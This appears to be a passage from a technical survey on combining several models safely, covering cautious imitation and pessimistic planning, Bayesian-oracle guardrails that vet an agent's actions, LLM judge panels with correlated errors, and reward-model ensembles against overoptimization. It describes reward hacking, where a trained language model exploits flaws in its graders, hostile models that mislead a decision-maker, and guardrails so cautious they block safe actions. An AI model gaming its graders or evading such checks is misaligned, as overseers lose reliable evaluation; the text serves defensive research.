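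The limiter has two further weaknesses. It counts only a rating's immediate effect on the prediction, so an attacker may be able to do more harm by misleading the system about later items. It also needs feedback before it can give a model more weight. If a model's only distinctive prediction is a rare disaster, that feedback can't come before the disaster happens, so the limiter would give the warning almost no weight.

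Christiano worked on a related problem in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2016), where users repeatedly decide whether to deal with each other. His protocol limits the damage each malicious or incompetent user can do, and the worst-case loss per user doesn't depend on the number of users. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can use the same system.

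### Acting only where the models agree

Another defence is to act only when all plausible models support the action and otherwise ask for help. Cohen and colleagues apply this to a program that imitates a human demonstrator. The program assigns weights to models of how the demonstrator chooses actions and updates the weights whenever the demonstrator acts.

In each round, the program ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least a share α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. For each possible action, the program finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to that action, and takes the action with that probability. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the program asks the demonstrator to choose.

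For example, suppose one model gives a 70 percent probability that the demonstrator would turn left and 30 percent that they would turn right, while another gives each 50 percent. The program turns left with a probability of 50 percent, turns right with 30 percent and asks with 20 percent. If it also considers a third model, which gives turning right a probability of 100 percent, it never turns left on its own, still turns right with a probability of 30 percent and asks with 70 percent. Adding a hostile model can make the program ask more often, but it can't make the program more likely to choose any action itself.

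Cohen and colleagues proved that the true model stays among those the program takes seriously, in every round, with a probability of at least

$$1-\frac{\alpha}{w},$$

where *w* is the true model's prior weight. While it does, the program never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. They also proved a limit on the probability $\theta_t$ of asking in round *t*:

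$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\theta_t^3\right]\le\frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right),$$

where |*A*| is the number of possible actions. Because the sum is finite, the program asks less and less often.

One test of the program used a simulated travel agency. An employee chooses four restaurant features for each of three fussy clients, who leave if the choices clearly don't match their tastes. There were 531,441 possible models of the employee, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 rounds each, the program asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients made requests in about three-eighths of the rounds, so the program asked for help with roughly 4 percent of requests.

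With equal prior weights, the probability that the true model drops out is at most about five in a billion. But the limit on the sum of cubed asking probabilities is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is useless for estimating how much help the program will need. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a much better bound is possible. They suggest letting the demonstrator act for a while before the program takes over, so that the true model has more weight by then.

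They also proved that events that would be extremely unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the program, including disasters that nobody thought to describe. But the bound is loose, because it shrinks much more slowly than the event's probability under the demonstrator.

### Pessimistic planning

An imitator is useful mainly when someone already knows what to do. In Cohen and Hutter (2020), *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, the program instead makes its own plans and tries to maximize reward. It collects world models, starting with the highest-weighted, until they hold more than a share β of the total weight, say 95 percent. It then scores each plan by its expected reward under the model in this set that is worst for that plan, and chooses the plan with the highest score.

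A planner this cautious would rarely explore, so it can defer to a mentor. It draws a world model and a model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get. If that reward exceeds the planner's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if the planner's worst-case reward is zero, it lets the mentor choose the action. Cohen and Hutter proved that the probability of deferring approaches zero and that the planner eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

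Their safety theorem concerns any event *E* that has never happened before. The set of models must include a "doomsday" copy of the true model, which makes the same predictions until *E* happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The probability that the planner ever causes the first occurrence of *E* without the mentor choosing the action is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E},$$

where $w_E$ is the prior weight of the doomsday copy.

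The proof uses the same feature that made H dangerous. Until *E* happens, the copy and the true model make identical predictions, so no evidence can reduce the copy's weight relative to the true model's. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the models the planner considers. Any plan that causes *E* immediately then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the planner chooses a different plan or defers. The designers don't have to describe *E* or even know that it is possible.

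However, β may have to be extremely close to one. If the doomsday copy has a prior weight of one in a million, keeping the failure probability below 1 percent requires β to be at least 0.99999999. With β at 0.95, the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem also covers only events simple enough for the models to detect. Unless the set of models is very simple, the planner needs more computing power than anyone could provide.

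The theorem applies to any event that has never happened, whether good or bad. A sufficiently pessimistic planner would therefore leave the first use of a successful new treatment to its mentor. The planner can still improve on the mentor in familiar situations. If the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads always gives twice the reward, the planner eventually chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

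### A cautious bound on harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use a similar worst-case rule to check actions that another system proposes. They compare it to consulting a committee of experts, one of whom has the correct theory. If nobody knows which expert that is, the highest probability of harm that any of them gives is a safe upper limit. In practice, some theories are much less plausible than others, so the rule has to specify which ones to include.

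The main rule uses the same test as the imitation program. A theory counts if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest probability given by any theory that counts. This holds for every action at every time, even if conditions change. A *guardrail* based on this rule rejects an action if that highest probability exceeds a threshold.

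Suppose three theories have weights of 90, 9 and 1 percent, and an action's probability of harm under them is 0.1, 2 and 60 percent. The weighted average is about 0.9 percent. With α at 0.05, the theory with 1 percent of the weight is excluded, and the upper limit on the probability of harm is 2 percent. With α at 0.005, that theory is included and the limit is 60 percent. If the threshold for rejecting an action is 5 percent, lowering α from 0.05 to 0.005 changes the decision from approval to rejection.

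Bengio and colleagues also analyse a rule that doesn't require choosing α. It selects the theory with the highest product of weight and probability of harm, which in this example is the one that gives harm a 60 percent probability. After enough observations, the selected theory's probability of harm is at least as high as the true probability. But this requires the observations to be independent draws from the same distribution, and the theorem doesn't establish how many observations are enough.

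The guardrails were tested on a simulated game of up to 25 rounds, with ten possible actions per round. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game, so the highest-reward actions were also the most dangerous. There were 1,024 possible theories of how the rewards worked. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. When α was close to one, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average probability of harm.

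With equal prior weights, a 95 percent guarantee in this game requires α to be below about 0.00005. The theorem therefore applies only when α is very small, but very small values made the guardrail too cautious to be useful. Bengio and colleagues list how to limit this overcaution as an open problem.

The experiment also showed that capping the risk of each decision can leave the total risk high. One guardrail used the true theory and rejected any action with more than a 10 percent chance of an explosion, yet many games still ended in one. If every action carries a 10 percent risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 rounds is 93 percent. Keeping the total risk below 5 percent would require a limit of about 0.2 percent per action, or a lifetime limit on total risk, with each action's risk counted against it.

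### When the true model is missing

The guarantees for the imitator, the planner and the guardrail all assume that the true model is one of the components. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example of what can go wrong when it isn't. An agent sees a message promising a long run of rewards if it keeps taking an action that lowers its reward until a certain date. The agent complies, but the promised rewards don't come. It then sees a new message with an apology and the same promise for a later date.

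If the agent has a hypothesis for each date on which a promise might come true, but none on which such promises are always false, it can spend much of its life paying. Each date that passes without the promise coming true eliminates one hypothesis and leaves the later ones. This requires an unusual choice of prior weights, but it shows that ordinary updating may not correct the mistake. A worst-case rule wouldn't reliably help either, because it covers only the models the agent already has.

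Trial and error may also be impossible. Suppose one of two buttons leads to permanent happiness and the other to permanent misery, and nothing shows which is which. No learning method does well in both possible worlds. Asking a mentor for help solves the problem if the mentor knows the answer. But if the mentor is wrong in the same way as the models, the agent can't detect the error by consulting either.

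### The cost of a veto

The imitator, the planner and the guardrail all give each plausible model something close to a veto. In the example with S and H, the guardrail would have blocked the disastrous plan because S assigned that plan a 99.9 percent chance of failure. H could not have caused the plan to be carried out, but it could have blocked a good plan just as easily by predicting disaster.

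The protection also depends on having a safe alternative. If a driver can brake, swerve or continue, a hostile model that blocks two of these options forces the third, unless another model blocks it. When doing nothing is also dangerous, a model that blocks every action can cause an accident.

False alarms matter even without a hostile model. Suppose a company considers 1,000 actions, of which 990 are safe, and checks them with ten models. Each model independently flags 2 percent of the safe actions by mistake. The table compares a rule that blocks an action if at least one model flags it with a rule that requires at least two.

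| | One objection blocks | Two objections block |
|---|---|---|
| Safe actions refused, ordinary models | 181 | 16 |
| Safe actions refused if one model objects to everything | 990 | 165 |
| A danger that only one model detects | blocked | allowed |

Requiring two objections prevents a single model from blocking every action, and it allows about 165 more safe actions when all ten models are ordinary. But it also allows a dangerous action when only one model predicts the danger. If there is one such action among the 1,000, the single veto is better only if the harm is more than about 165 times the value of a safe action. A flawed product recommendation probably isn't that harmful, but an explosion at a chemical plant may well be.

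Asking for help makes false alarms less disruptive and lets the decision-maker learn from them. Suppose a model with 10 percent of the weight gives each of three actions a 90 percent chance of causing harm. A mentor approves all three and nothing goes wrong, as the other models predicted with near certainty. Each result cuts the model's weight relative to the others by a factor of about ten. After the third, the model has about 0.01 percent of the weight and no longer counts if α is 0.001.

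That doesn't work for a model whose predictions of harm are never tested. The doomsday copy predicts disaster only after an event that hasn't happened, so it keeps its veto for as long as the planner avoids the event. A hostile model could block a beneficial action indefinitely in the same way. To refute it, someone else would have to take the action first, and they would need a reason to believe that the warning is false.

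### Splitting a hypothesis to evade a cap

Any cap on individual hypotheses depends on how one counts them. Suppose one hypothesis has 40 percent of the weight and six others have 10 percent each. An action has a value of +3 under the large hypothesis and −1 under each of the others. The decision-maker caps all weights at 10 percent, then rescales them to sum to one.

| | Combined share of the large hypothesis | Average value of the action |
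|---|---|---|
| No cap | 40% | 0.6 |
| 10% cap, written as one hypothesis | 14.3% | −0.43 |
| 10% cap, written as four variants | 40% | 0.6 |

The four variants could make the same predictions about everything except whether it will rain on two particular days in the next century. Each has 10 percent of the weight, so the cap doesn't affect any of them. A scientist may split a theory this way by accident, by describing it in more detail than its rivals.

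The advantage from splitting a hypothesis comes from the cap. In an uncapped Bayesian mixture, specifying the weather on two days takes two extra bits, so under the universal prior each of the four variants gets a quarter of the original weight and the total stays the same.

When a hypothesis needs a minimum weight α to veto an action, splitting it has the opposite effect. Suppose α is 1 percent and a hypothesis with 2 percent of the weight predicts a disaster. It can block the action as a single hypothesis, but not if it is split into four variants with 0.5 percent each, because none of them reaches the minimum. Describing a warning in too much detail can therefore remove its veto.

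One remedy is to cap groups of similar hypotheses instead of individual ones. Grouping by past predictions puts the four variants together, but it also makes the hostile model H and the sound model S share one cap, because they have made identical predictions. Grouping by recommended action separates H from S, but it caps the weight of every conclusion regardless of the evidence. If ten independent lines of research all support the same action, their combined weight can't exceed that of one.

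Grouping models by origin is often better. Models that use the same data, come from the same laboratory or make the same key assumption can share one allowance, divided among any variants. This follows the influence limiter, which gives each of *n* identities a starting allowance of *c*/*n* so that the total doesn't grow when an attacker uses all of them. Someone still has to judge which assumptions are important enough to define a group of hypotheses, and a hostile designer can make two related models look independent.

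The decision-maker can also choose a rule that isn't affected by splitting a hypothesis into variants. A weighted median depends only on the total weight at each value, so four variants with 10 percent each have the same influence as one hypothesis with 40 percent. The same is true of clipping the values before taking a weighted average. But neither rule would have stopped H once it had 99 percent of the weight.

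Fake identities are easier to control when each one takes money or effort to create. For example, a website can require a verified phone number for each account, and a company can charge for submitting a forecast. Resnick and Sami mention a voting method by Liad Wagman and Vincent Conitzer that relies on such a requirement and limits how much each participant can change the outcome. Writing another variant of a hypothesis takes almost no effort, so anyone who caps hypotheses needs a rule for dividing the allowance before counting them.

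## Panels of language models that grade answers

Developers often use language models to grade the answers of other language models, because human graders are slow and expensive. Each of these *judges* reads a question, an answer and a list of criteria, then writes its scores as text, and a small program extracts them. Any one judge has biases, so a developer may ask several models and average their scores, an approach that Pat Verga and colleagues introduced in 2024. But judges with different names, like variants of one hypothesis, can be so similar that each adds little to the others.

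### How a single judge fails

Acharya and colleagues describe several ways a single judge can fail badly. If the program can't read the judge's output, it may record a zero for every criterion. A judge may also give nearly everything the top score, grade one criterion well and another very poorly, or produce numbers outside the scale.

Acharya and colleagues measured how often judges produce unreadable outputs. Across 13 judges, the average rate was 0.6 percent on HelpSteer 2, a set of answers with human ratings, and 3.4 percent on its multilingual successor, HelpSteer 3. They give the highest rate as 33 percent, for the smallest judge on multilingual prompts. But their chart for the 13 judges shows no rate above 16 percent, and the rates in it average 3.4 percent. The 33 percent therefore probably belongs to one of three other judges that they ran only on HelpSteer 3.

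Unreadable output is easy to detect, so a developer can run the judge again or leave it out of the average. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 language models check feedback on students' faulty Python programs, and 9.7 percent of the verdicts were missing or malformed. They used majority votes to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, and the estimates were off by as much as 14.8 percentage points. Repairing most of the missing verdicts cut the largest error to 4.8 points without changing the voting rule.

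### The geometric median

Acharya and colleagues propose RoPoLL, which treats each judge's scores as a vector, with one number per criterion, and combines the vectors using their geometric median instead of their average. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. Each judge in effect pulls the result towards its own scores. This pull grows with distance in an average, but is equally strong at any distance in a geometric median, which settles where the pulls balance.

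Suppose two reliable judges score an answer (2, 3) and (3, 2) for correctness and clarity, while a third produces unreadable output that the program records as (0, 0).

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of the two sound judges | (2.5, 2.5) |
| Average of all three | (1.67, 1.67) |
| Median of each criterion separately | (2, 2) |
| Geometric median | (2.21, 2.21) |

If the third judge's scores were (−1000, −1000), the average would be about −332 on both criteria, but neither median would change.

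Acharya and colleagues rejected the trimmed mean because the developer has to choose how much to trim without knowing how many scores are false, and the coordinate-wise median because it treats each criterion separately. In their example, the correct scores are (2.5, 2.5) on a scale from 0 to 5, and a failed judge gives (0, 5). Each number is a possible score, but the pair is far from the correct scores. The example only weakly supports their objection, because if three sound judges are all close to (2.5, 2.5), the coordinate-wise median stays close too. The geometric median has an advantage when the sound judges disagree, as in the table. Both medians have a breakdown point of about one half, so a panel of three can withstand one failed judge but not two.

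### Tests with injected errors

The 13 judges in the experiments ranged from 4 billion to 675 billion parameters. HelpSteer 2 has human scores from 0 to 4 on five criteria, and UltraFeedback has GPT-4 scores on four criteria. HelpSteer 3 has a single number for each comparison of two answers, so the geometric median is the ordinary median. Acharya and colleagues formed panels of three and replaced up to 50 percent of the judges' scores with false ones. The table gives the root-mean-square error where they report it, and the panels differ between rows.

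| False scores | Average | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly far outside the scale (40%, HelpSteer 2) | 4,951 | 9.2 |
| Top or bottom score at random on each criterion (30%, HelpSteer 2) | about 1.45 | 1.18 |
| All zeros, or the correct scores reversed | similar | within 0.3 of the average |
| Correct scores plus unbiased noise | slightly better | slightly worse |
| None | baseline | up to 6.4% more error |

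The average can do better than the median when failed judges record zeros, because two of the three judges sometimes fail together. If an answer deserves a 3 but two judges record a 0, the median is 0 and the average is 1. When half of all scores are replaced with zeros, at least two judges fail in half of the cases. The average also does better when the noise is unbiased, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

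The coordinate-wise median did about as well as the geometric median against values outside the scale, but did worse than it against random top and bottom scores. In the second test, the geometric median had 19 percent less error than the average of the same three judges, which is the best evidence for RoPoLL. But the experimenters chose the false scores and how often they occurred. Acharya and colleagues call a large test on natural failures the most important next step.

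### What clipping would already achieve

The proof that an average of judges' scores can have unlimited error relies on one judge's false scores getting farther from the truth as the panel grows, which requires scores outside the grading scale. On a scale from 0 to 4, a score can be wrong by at most 4. If judges fail in a share α of cases and are otherwise right on average, the bias of the panel's average is therefore at most 4α, or 0.14 points at a failure rate of 3.4 percent and 0.02 points at 0.6 percent.

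A developer can enforce the limit by clipping each score to the scale. Clipping rarely changes natural scores. Before Acharya and colleagues injected any errors, every score from the 13 judges on HelpSteer 2 lay between −1 and 4. The geometric median's error of 9.2 in the most extreme test is far too large to be useful, since a program that gave every answer a 2 could never be off by more than 2 on any criterion.

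A simplified calculation shows how much of the largest gain clipping alone would achieve. It assumes that an answer deserves a 2 on a single criterion, that sound judges always give it a 2, and that false scores follow the distribution from the extreme test but the program clips them to the scale. With 40 percent false scores, the average of three judges has a root-mean-square error of about 0.8 and the median about 1.0. With 10 percent false scores, the average has an error of 0.37 and the median 0.27. Clipping therefore removes nearly all of the difference between 4,951 and 9.2. After clipping, using the median instead of the average reduces the error only modestly, and can increase it when many judges fail.

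### How many independent judges a panel is worth

These tests corrupted each judge's scores separately. When judges make the same mistakes, a larger panel helps much less than its size suggests. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive the effect from the variance of an average. Suppose there are *J* judges, each with an error variance of σ², and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ. The sum of the errors has *J* variance terms of σ² and *J*(*J* − 1) covariance terms of ρσ². Dividing by *J*² gives the variance of the average error:

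$$\frac{J\sigma^2+J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{J}\bigl(1+(J-1)\rho\bigr).$$

Independent judges would have a variance of σ² divided by their number. The panel is therefore worth

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are worth 9/4.52, or 1.99. However many judges one adds at that correlation, the panel is never worth more than 1/0.44, or about 2.3.

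*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured these correlations for nine models from seven companies on four tasks. MNLI and SNLI ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. AlphaNLI asks which of two explanations fits a story better. For these three tasks, the correct answer is the majority view of 100 people. RewardBench asks which of two responses is better and has its own answer key. Kohli used 1,000 items from each task and simulated how accurate the models' majority vote would be if they erred independently.

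| Task | Effective number of judges | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge matched or beat the panel every time, although identifying that judge requires the correct answers. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Weighting judges by their accuracy, or by a standard statistical estimate of it, closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the actual majority and the simulated one.

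Choosing models from different companies did not prevent strong correlations. The three most strongly correlated pairs on MNLI each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

Some shared errors have a known cause. On RewardBench, all nine judges tended to prefer the response labelled A. Among the eight judges in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the more accurate judges had less of this bias, but one of the strongest still changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts when the two responses swapped places. Showing the responses in a different order to different judges would at least stop this preference from biasing the whole panel toward the same response.

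Mistakes in the answer key can make judges look more correlated than they are. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in the reference scores looks exactly like an error that all judges share. This is a concern for Kohli's language tasks, where people often disagreed about the right answer. But even on the MNLI items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent judges. Using a different panel, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that randomly reversing up to 10 percent of the answer key raised the measured correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226.

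They also tested newer models. On 400 RewardBench pairs, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92 percent of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. A mixed panel of six leading models and five small open ones was equivalent to 3.83, but its majority vote was right on only 91.5 percent of pairs, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models alone. The effective number of judges measures how much averaging reduces variance, so adding judges that make different mistakes can raise it even if they make more mistakes.

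### Failures that every model shares

The average correlation also doesn't show how often all the judges are wrong together. Suppose each of three judges is wrong half the time and their errors have no pairwise correlation. If the errors are fully independent, all three judges are wrong 12.5 percent of the time. The same error rates and pairwise correlations still hold if the number of wrong judges is always odd, or always even, with each possible combination equally likely. In the odd case, all three are wrong 25 percent of the time. In the even case, all three are never wrong together, but the majority is wrong 75 percent of the time.

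Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers failed on the same questions. All of them failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, so no vote or other rule that selects one of the models' answers could have been right on more than 94.8 percent. Statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail together on 2.1 to 2.3 percent of the problems. The rates may differ for judges, because these models were answering questions rather than grading answers.

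Question format made a large difference. At least one model correctly answered each of 79 graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form. When the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed the same 10 questions, according to a panel of five language-model judges. On a multiple-choice question, at least one model may guess correctly, while an open question has many possible wrong answers and no options to guess from. All these counts are small, and for the mathematics problems Chen gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.0 to 8.1 percent.

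### When the dissenting judge is right

When most judges share a mistake, the median and the trimmed mean discard the only correct score, just as they discard a disaster prediction made by only one world model. If eight judges give a fluent but wrong answer a 4 and the ninth notices the mistake and gives the answer a 1, both rules return 4.

No one can tell from the scores alone that this has happened. If every judge gives an answer a 4, the answer may deserve a 4, or it may deserve a 1 and every judge may have overrated it by 3. Afrin and Shihab prove that adding any amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged.

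In the study of feedback on Python programs, most judges correctly accepted more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught only 19.2 percent of the invalid items. Jain and colleagues instead rejected feedback whenever at least four of the 14 judges called it invalid. This caught 30.9 percent of the invalid items and reduced the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback from 4.8 to 2.8 percentage points. Missing verdicts don't count toward the four.

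However, part of the improvement comes from errors that cancel. In 1,000 pieces of feedback with 75 invalid ones, the four-vote rule would catch about 23 of the invalid ones and wrongly reject about 42 valid ones. The total of 65 rejections is close to 75, so the estimated share of invalid feedback is fairly accurate, even though most of the rejected feedback is valid. The researchers also needed human labels to find that four was the best number of votes.

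Low scores are worth keeping in some other tasks too. *LEXam* (2025) found that the most effective way to combine three judges' grades on law exams was to take the lowest score. This works for judges that are usually too generous, but it would make the scores less accurate if the judges were harsh or a program turned unreadable output into zeros.

Another approach is to identify groups of judges that fail together. Hossain and colleagues found 319 RewardBench pairs on which the majority of their ten-judge panel was wrong. Removing one group of correlated judges made the majority right on 104 of them. But this calculation used the correct answers, and no fixed rule for discounting correlated judges consistently beat a plain majority. The correlation can also be misleading. When they reversed the answer key on selected pairs to imitate a group of judges failing together, the panel's effective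 number of judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0 while its decisions became less accurate.

Correcting a shared error requires information from outside the panel, such as human labels or tests that run the code. Jain and colleagues used human labels on feedback from five models to estimate how often each judge accepts valid and invalid items, then used those rates to correct their estimates for a new model. The largest error fell to 1.2 percentage points. The labelling took about 200 hours of work. The correction assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same for a new model's answers, which is doubtful if developers have trained that model to score well with the panel.

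## Ensembles of reward models under optimization

When developers train a language model to score well with its graders, its answers change, and the changes favour whatever the graders overrate.

### How a score steers a language model

The graders in this setting are usually reward models, which output a number directly instead of writing out a verdict. Developers train a reward model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, after a person has marked the better one. The standard method assumes that a person prefers response *a* to response *b* with probability

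$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}},$$

where *r* is the reward model's score. A difference of 0 means even odds, and a difference of 2 means 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

Developers can then use the scores in two ways. In *best-of-n selection*, the language model writes *n* responses and the user gets the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, developers change the language model so that it writes high-scoring responses more often. They usually subtract a *KL penalty* from the score, which grows as the model's response probabilities move away from those of the original model.

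Both methods search for high-scoring responses, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overestimates its quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, attributes this problem to developers first estimating the objective from data and then optimizing the estimate. Estimation error can also make the best-looking of ten worthless charities look good, but a language model can write thousands of responses to choose from, which creates more chances for a large error.

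Suppose a reward model scores ordinary responses correctly, and their quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One response in 1,000 has a flaw that the reward model scores as a strength, so its quality is −3 but its score is 6. The table shows the average result of best-of-*n* selection.

| Responses sampled | Score of the selected response | Its true quality |
|---|---|---|
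| 16 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | −0.7 |
| 10,000 | 6.0 | −3.0 |

In *overoptimization*, the reward model's score keeps rising as the search covers more responses, but true quality peaks at about 70 responses and then collapses. Testing the reward model on 100 random responses would miss its flaw 90 percent of the time, but a search through 10,000 almost always finds a response that exploits it. The reason for using several reward models is that a second one with different flaws would probably give that response a low score.

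### Four ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining scores. One is the mean. Another is the minimum, which can't overrate a response as long as at least one member doesn't. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement. If $r_1,\dots,r_k$ are the members' scores and *m* is their mean, the *variance-penalized score* is

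$$m-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-m)^2,$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Other researchers have also used the median.

Suppose five reward models score three responses. Response A has a true quality of 2 and gets scores of 1.5, 2, 2, 2 and 2.5. Response B has a true quality of 1. Four models give it 1, but the fifth mistakenly gives it 8. Response C has a true quality of 4. Four models give it 4, but the fifth mistakenly gives it 0.

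| Rule | A (quality 2) | B (quality 1) | C (quality 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Median | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Minimum | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Variance-penalized, λ = 0.5 | 1.95 | −1.52 | 1.92 |

If only A and B are available, the mean selects B, the inflated response, and the other three rules select A. If C is also available, the mean and the median select it. The minimum ranks C last, and the variance penalty narrowly prefers A. Both rules reject C, the best response, because one member gives it a low score.

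The variance penalty gives B a score of −1.52, although no member scored it below 1. If the inflated score were 80 instead of 8, the result would be about −482. One member can therefore block a response by scoring it too high.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, a theoretical paper, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from a single formula. Imagine an opponent who tries to lower the expected score by shifting probability from generous members to strict ones, and who pays a price for doing so. The lowest total of score and price is

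$$-\beta\log\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}e^{-r_i/\beta}\right),$$

where β sets the price. The formula approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks to zero. For normally distributed scores, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so a λ of 0.5 corresponds to a β of 1. At that value the full formula gives 1.95 for A, 1.22 for B and 1.54 for C, and it can never fall below the lowest member's score. The variance penalty goes wrong on B because B's scores are nothing like a normal distribution.

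Hahami and colleagues also suggest setting β equal to the strength of the KL penalty, so that developers don't have to choose λ. But Coste and colleagues mostly used a KL penalty of 0.01, which would imply a λ of 50, a hundred times the 0.5 they used. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that β need not equal the strength of the KL penalty. They also calculate that with five members, the estimated variance has a typical error of 71 percent, so the variance penalty is imprecise whatever its strength.

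### Aligning the zero points

The preference formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to every score that a model gives for a prompt therefore does not change its training, so each reward model has an arbitrary zero point that can differ from prompt to prompt. This does not affect how the mean ranks responses to a prompt, but *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that it can make medians and minima meaningless.

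| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response X | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Response Y | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| X, after adding 10 to model 1 | 13 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Y, after adding 10 to model 1 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

X has a higher mean score than Y by one point in both cases. Taking the minimum switches the choice from X to Y, because model 2 now always gives the lower score and so determines the choice alone. The variance penalty with λ = 0.5 also switches the choice to Y, because the gap between the zero points is counted as disagreement about the responses.

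Eisenstein and colleagues fix this during training by adding a small penalty on the square of the two scores' sum, which pulls the average of each pair towards zero. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factually consistent, already have a fixed zero point. Rescaling each model once over a whole data set is not enough because it leaves the differences between prompts in place, as Afrin and Shihab note.

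### The first test, with a model in place of the truth

Coste and colleagues were the first to study ensembles as a defence against overoptimization in language models. Asking people to rate thousands of responses per prompt would cost too much, so they borrowed a method from Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, in which a larger "gold" reward model stands in for human judgement. Their 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled responses to 46,000 prompts, and they trained five much smaller reward models on those labels. In the main experiments, the smaller models had 44 million parameters each and differed only in their random seeds, which set the scoring layer's starting values and the order of the data. Because human annotators often disagree, Coste and colleagues also ran a version with 25 percent of the labels reversed.

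In best-of-*n* selection with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, whether or not a quarter of the labels were reversed. The mean overoptimized when they were. All three rules beat a single reward model, by about 30 percent with clean labels and up to 75 percent with noisy ones.

The mean looks clearly worse than the minimum and the variance penalty by gold score, but the three rules have nearly the same win rates. At 12,500 responses with noisy labels, the mean's selection got a higher gold score than a single reward model's selection 57.8 percent of the time. The figures for the minimum and the variance penalty were 58.3 and 58.2 percent.

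The rules differed more clearly in reinforcement learning. With the smallest reward models, of 7 million parameters, the language model trained on the mean won 50.8 percent of comparisons with language models trained on single reward models. The win rate was 57.9 percent with the minimum and 59.0 percent with the variance penalty. Neither of these two rules stopped overoptimization by itself, but both did when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which kept the language model so close to its starting point that it improved much less.

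Coste and colleagues also measured how much the five members disagreed during training. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the language model optimized the mean score, but only about 20 percent when it optimized the variance-penalized score. As expected, optimizing the mean let the language model drift towards responses that some members overrated. This could not have been predicted from accuracy on held-out data, since the reward model that fitted those data worst was one that did not overoptimize.

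The sample answers show that a language model trained with an ensemble can still get facts wrong, which these scores don't capture. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a model trained with a single reward model wrote a long paragraph that kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The models trained with the minimum and the variance penalty wrote readable answers, but placed the airport 43 and 70 miles from the city, when it is about 14 miles away.

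### Errors that every member shares

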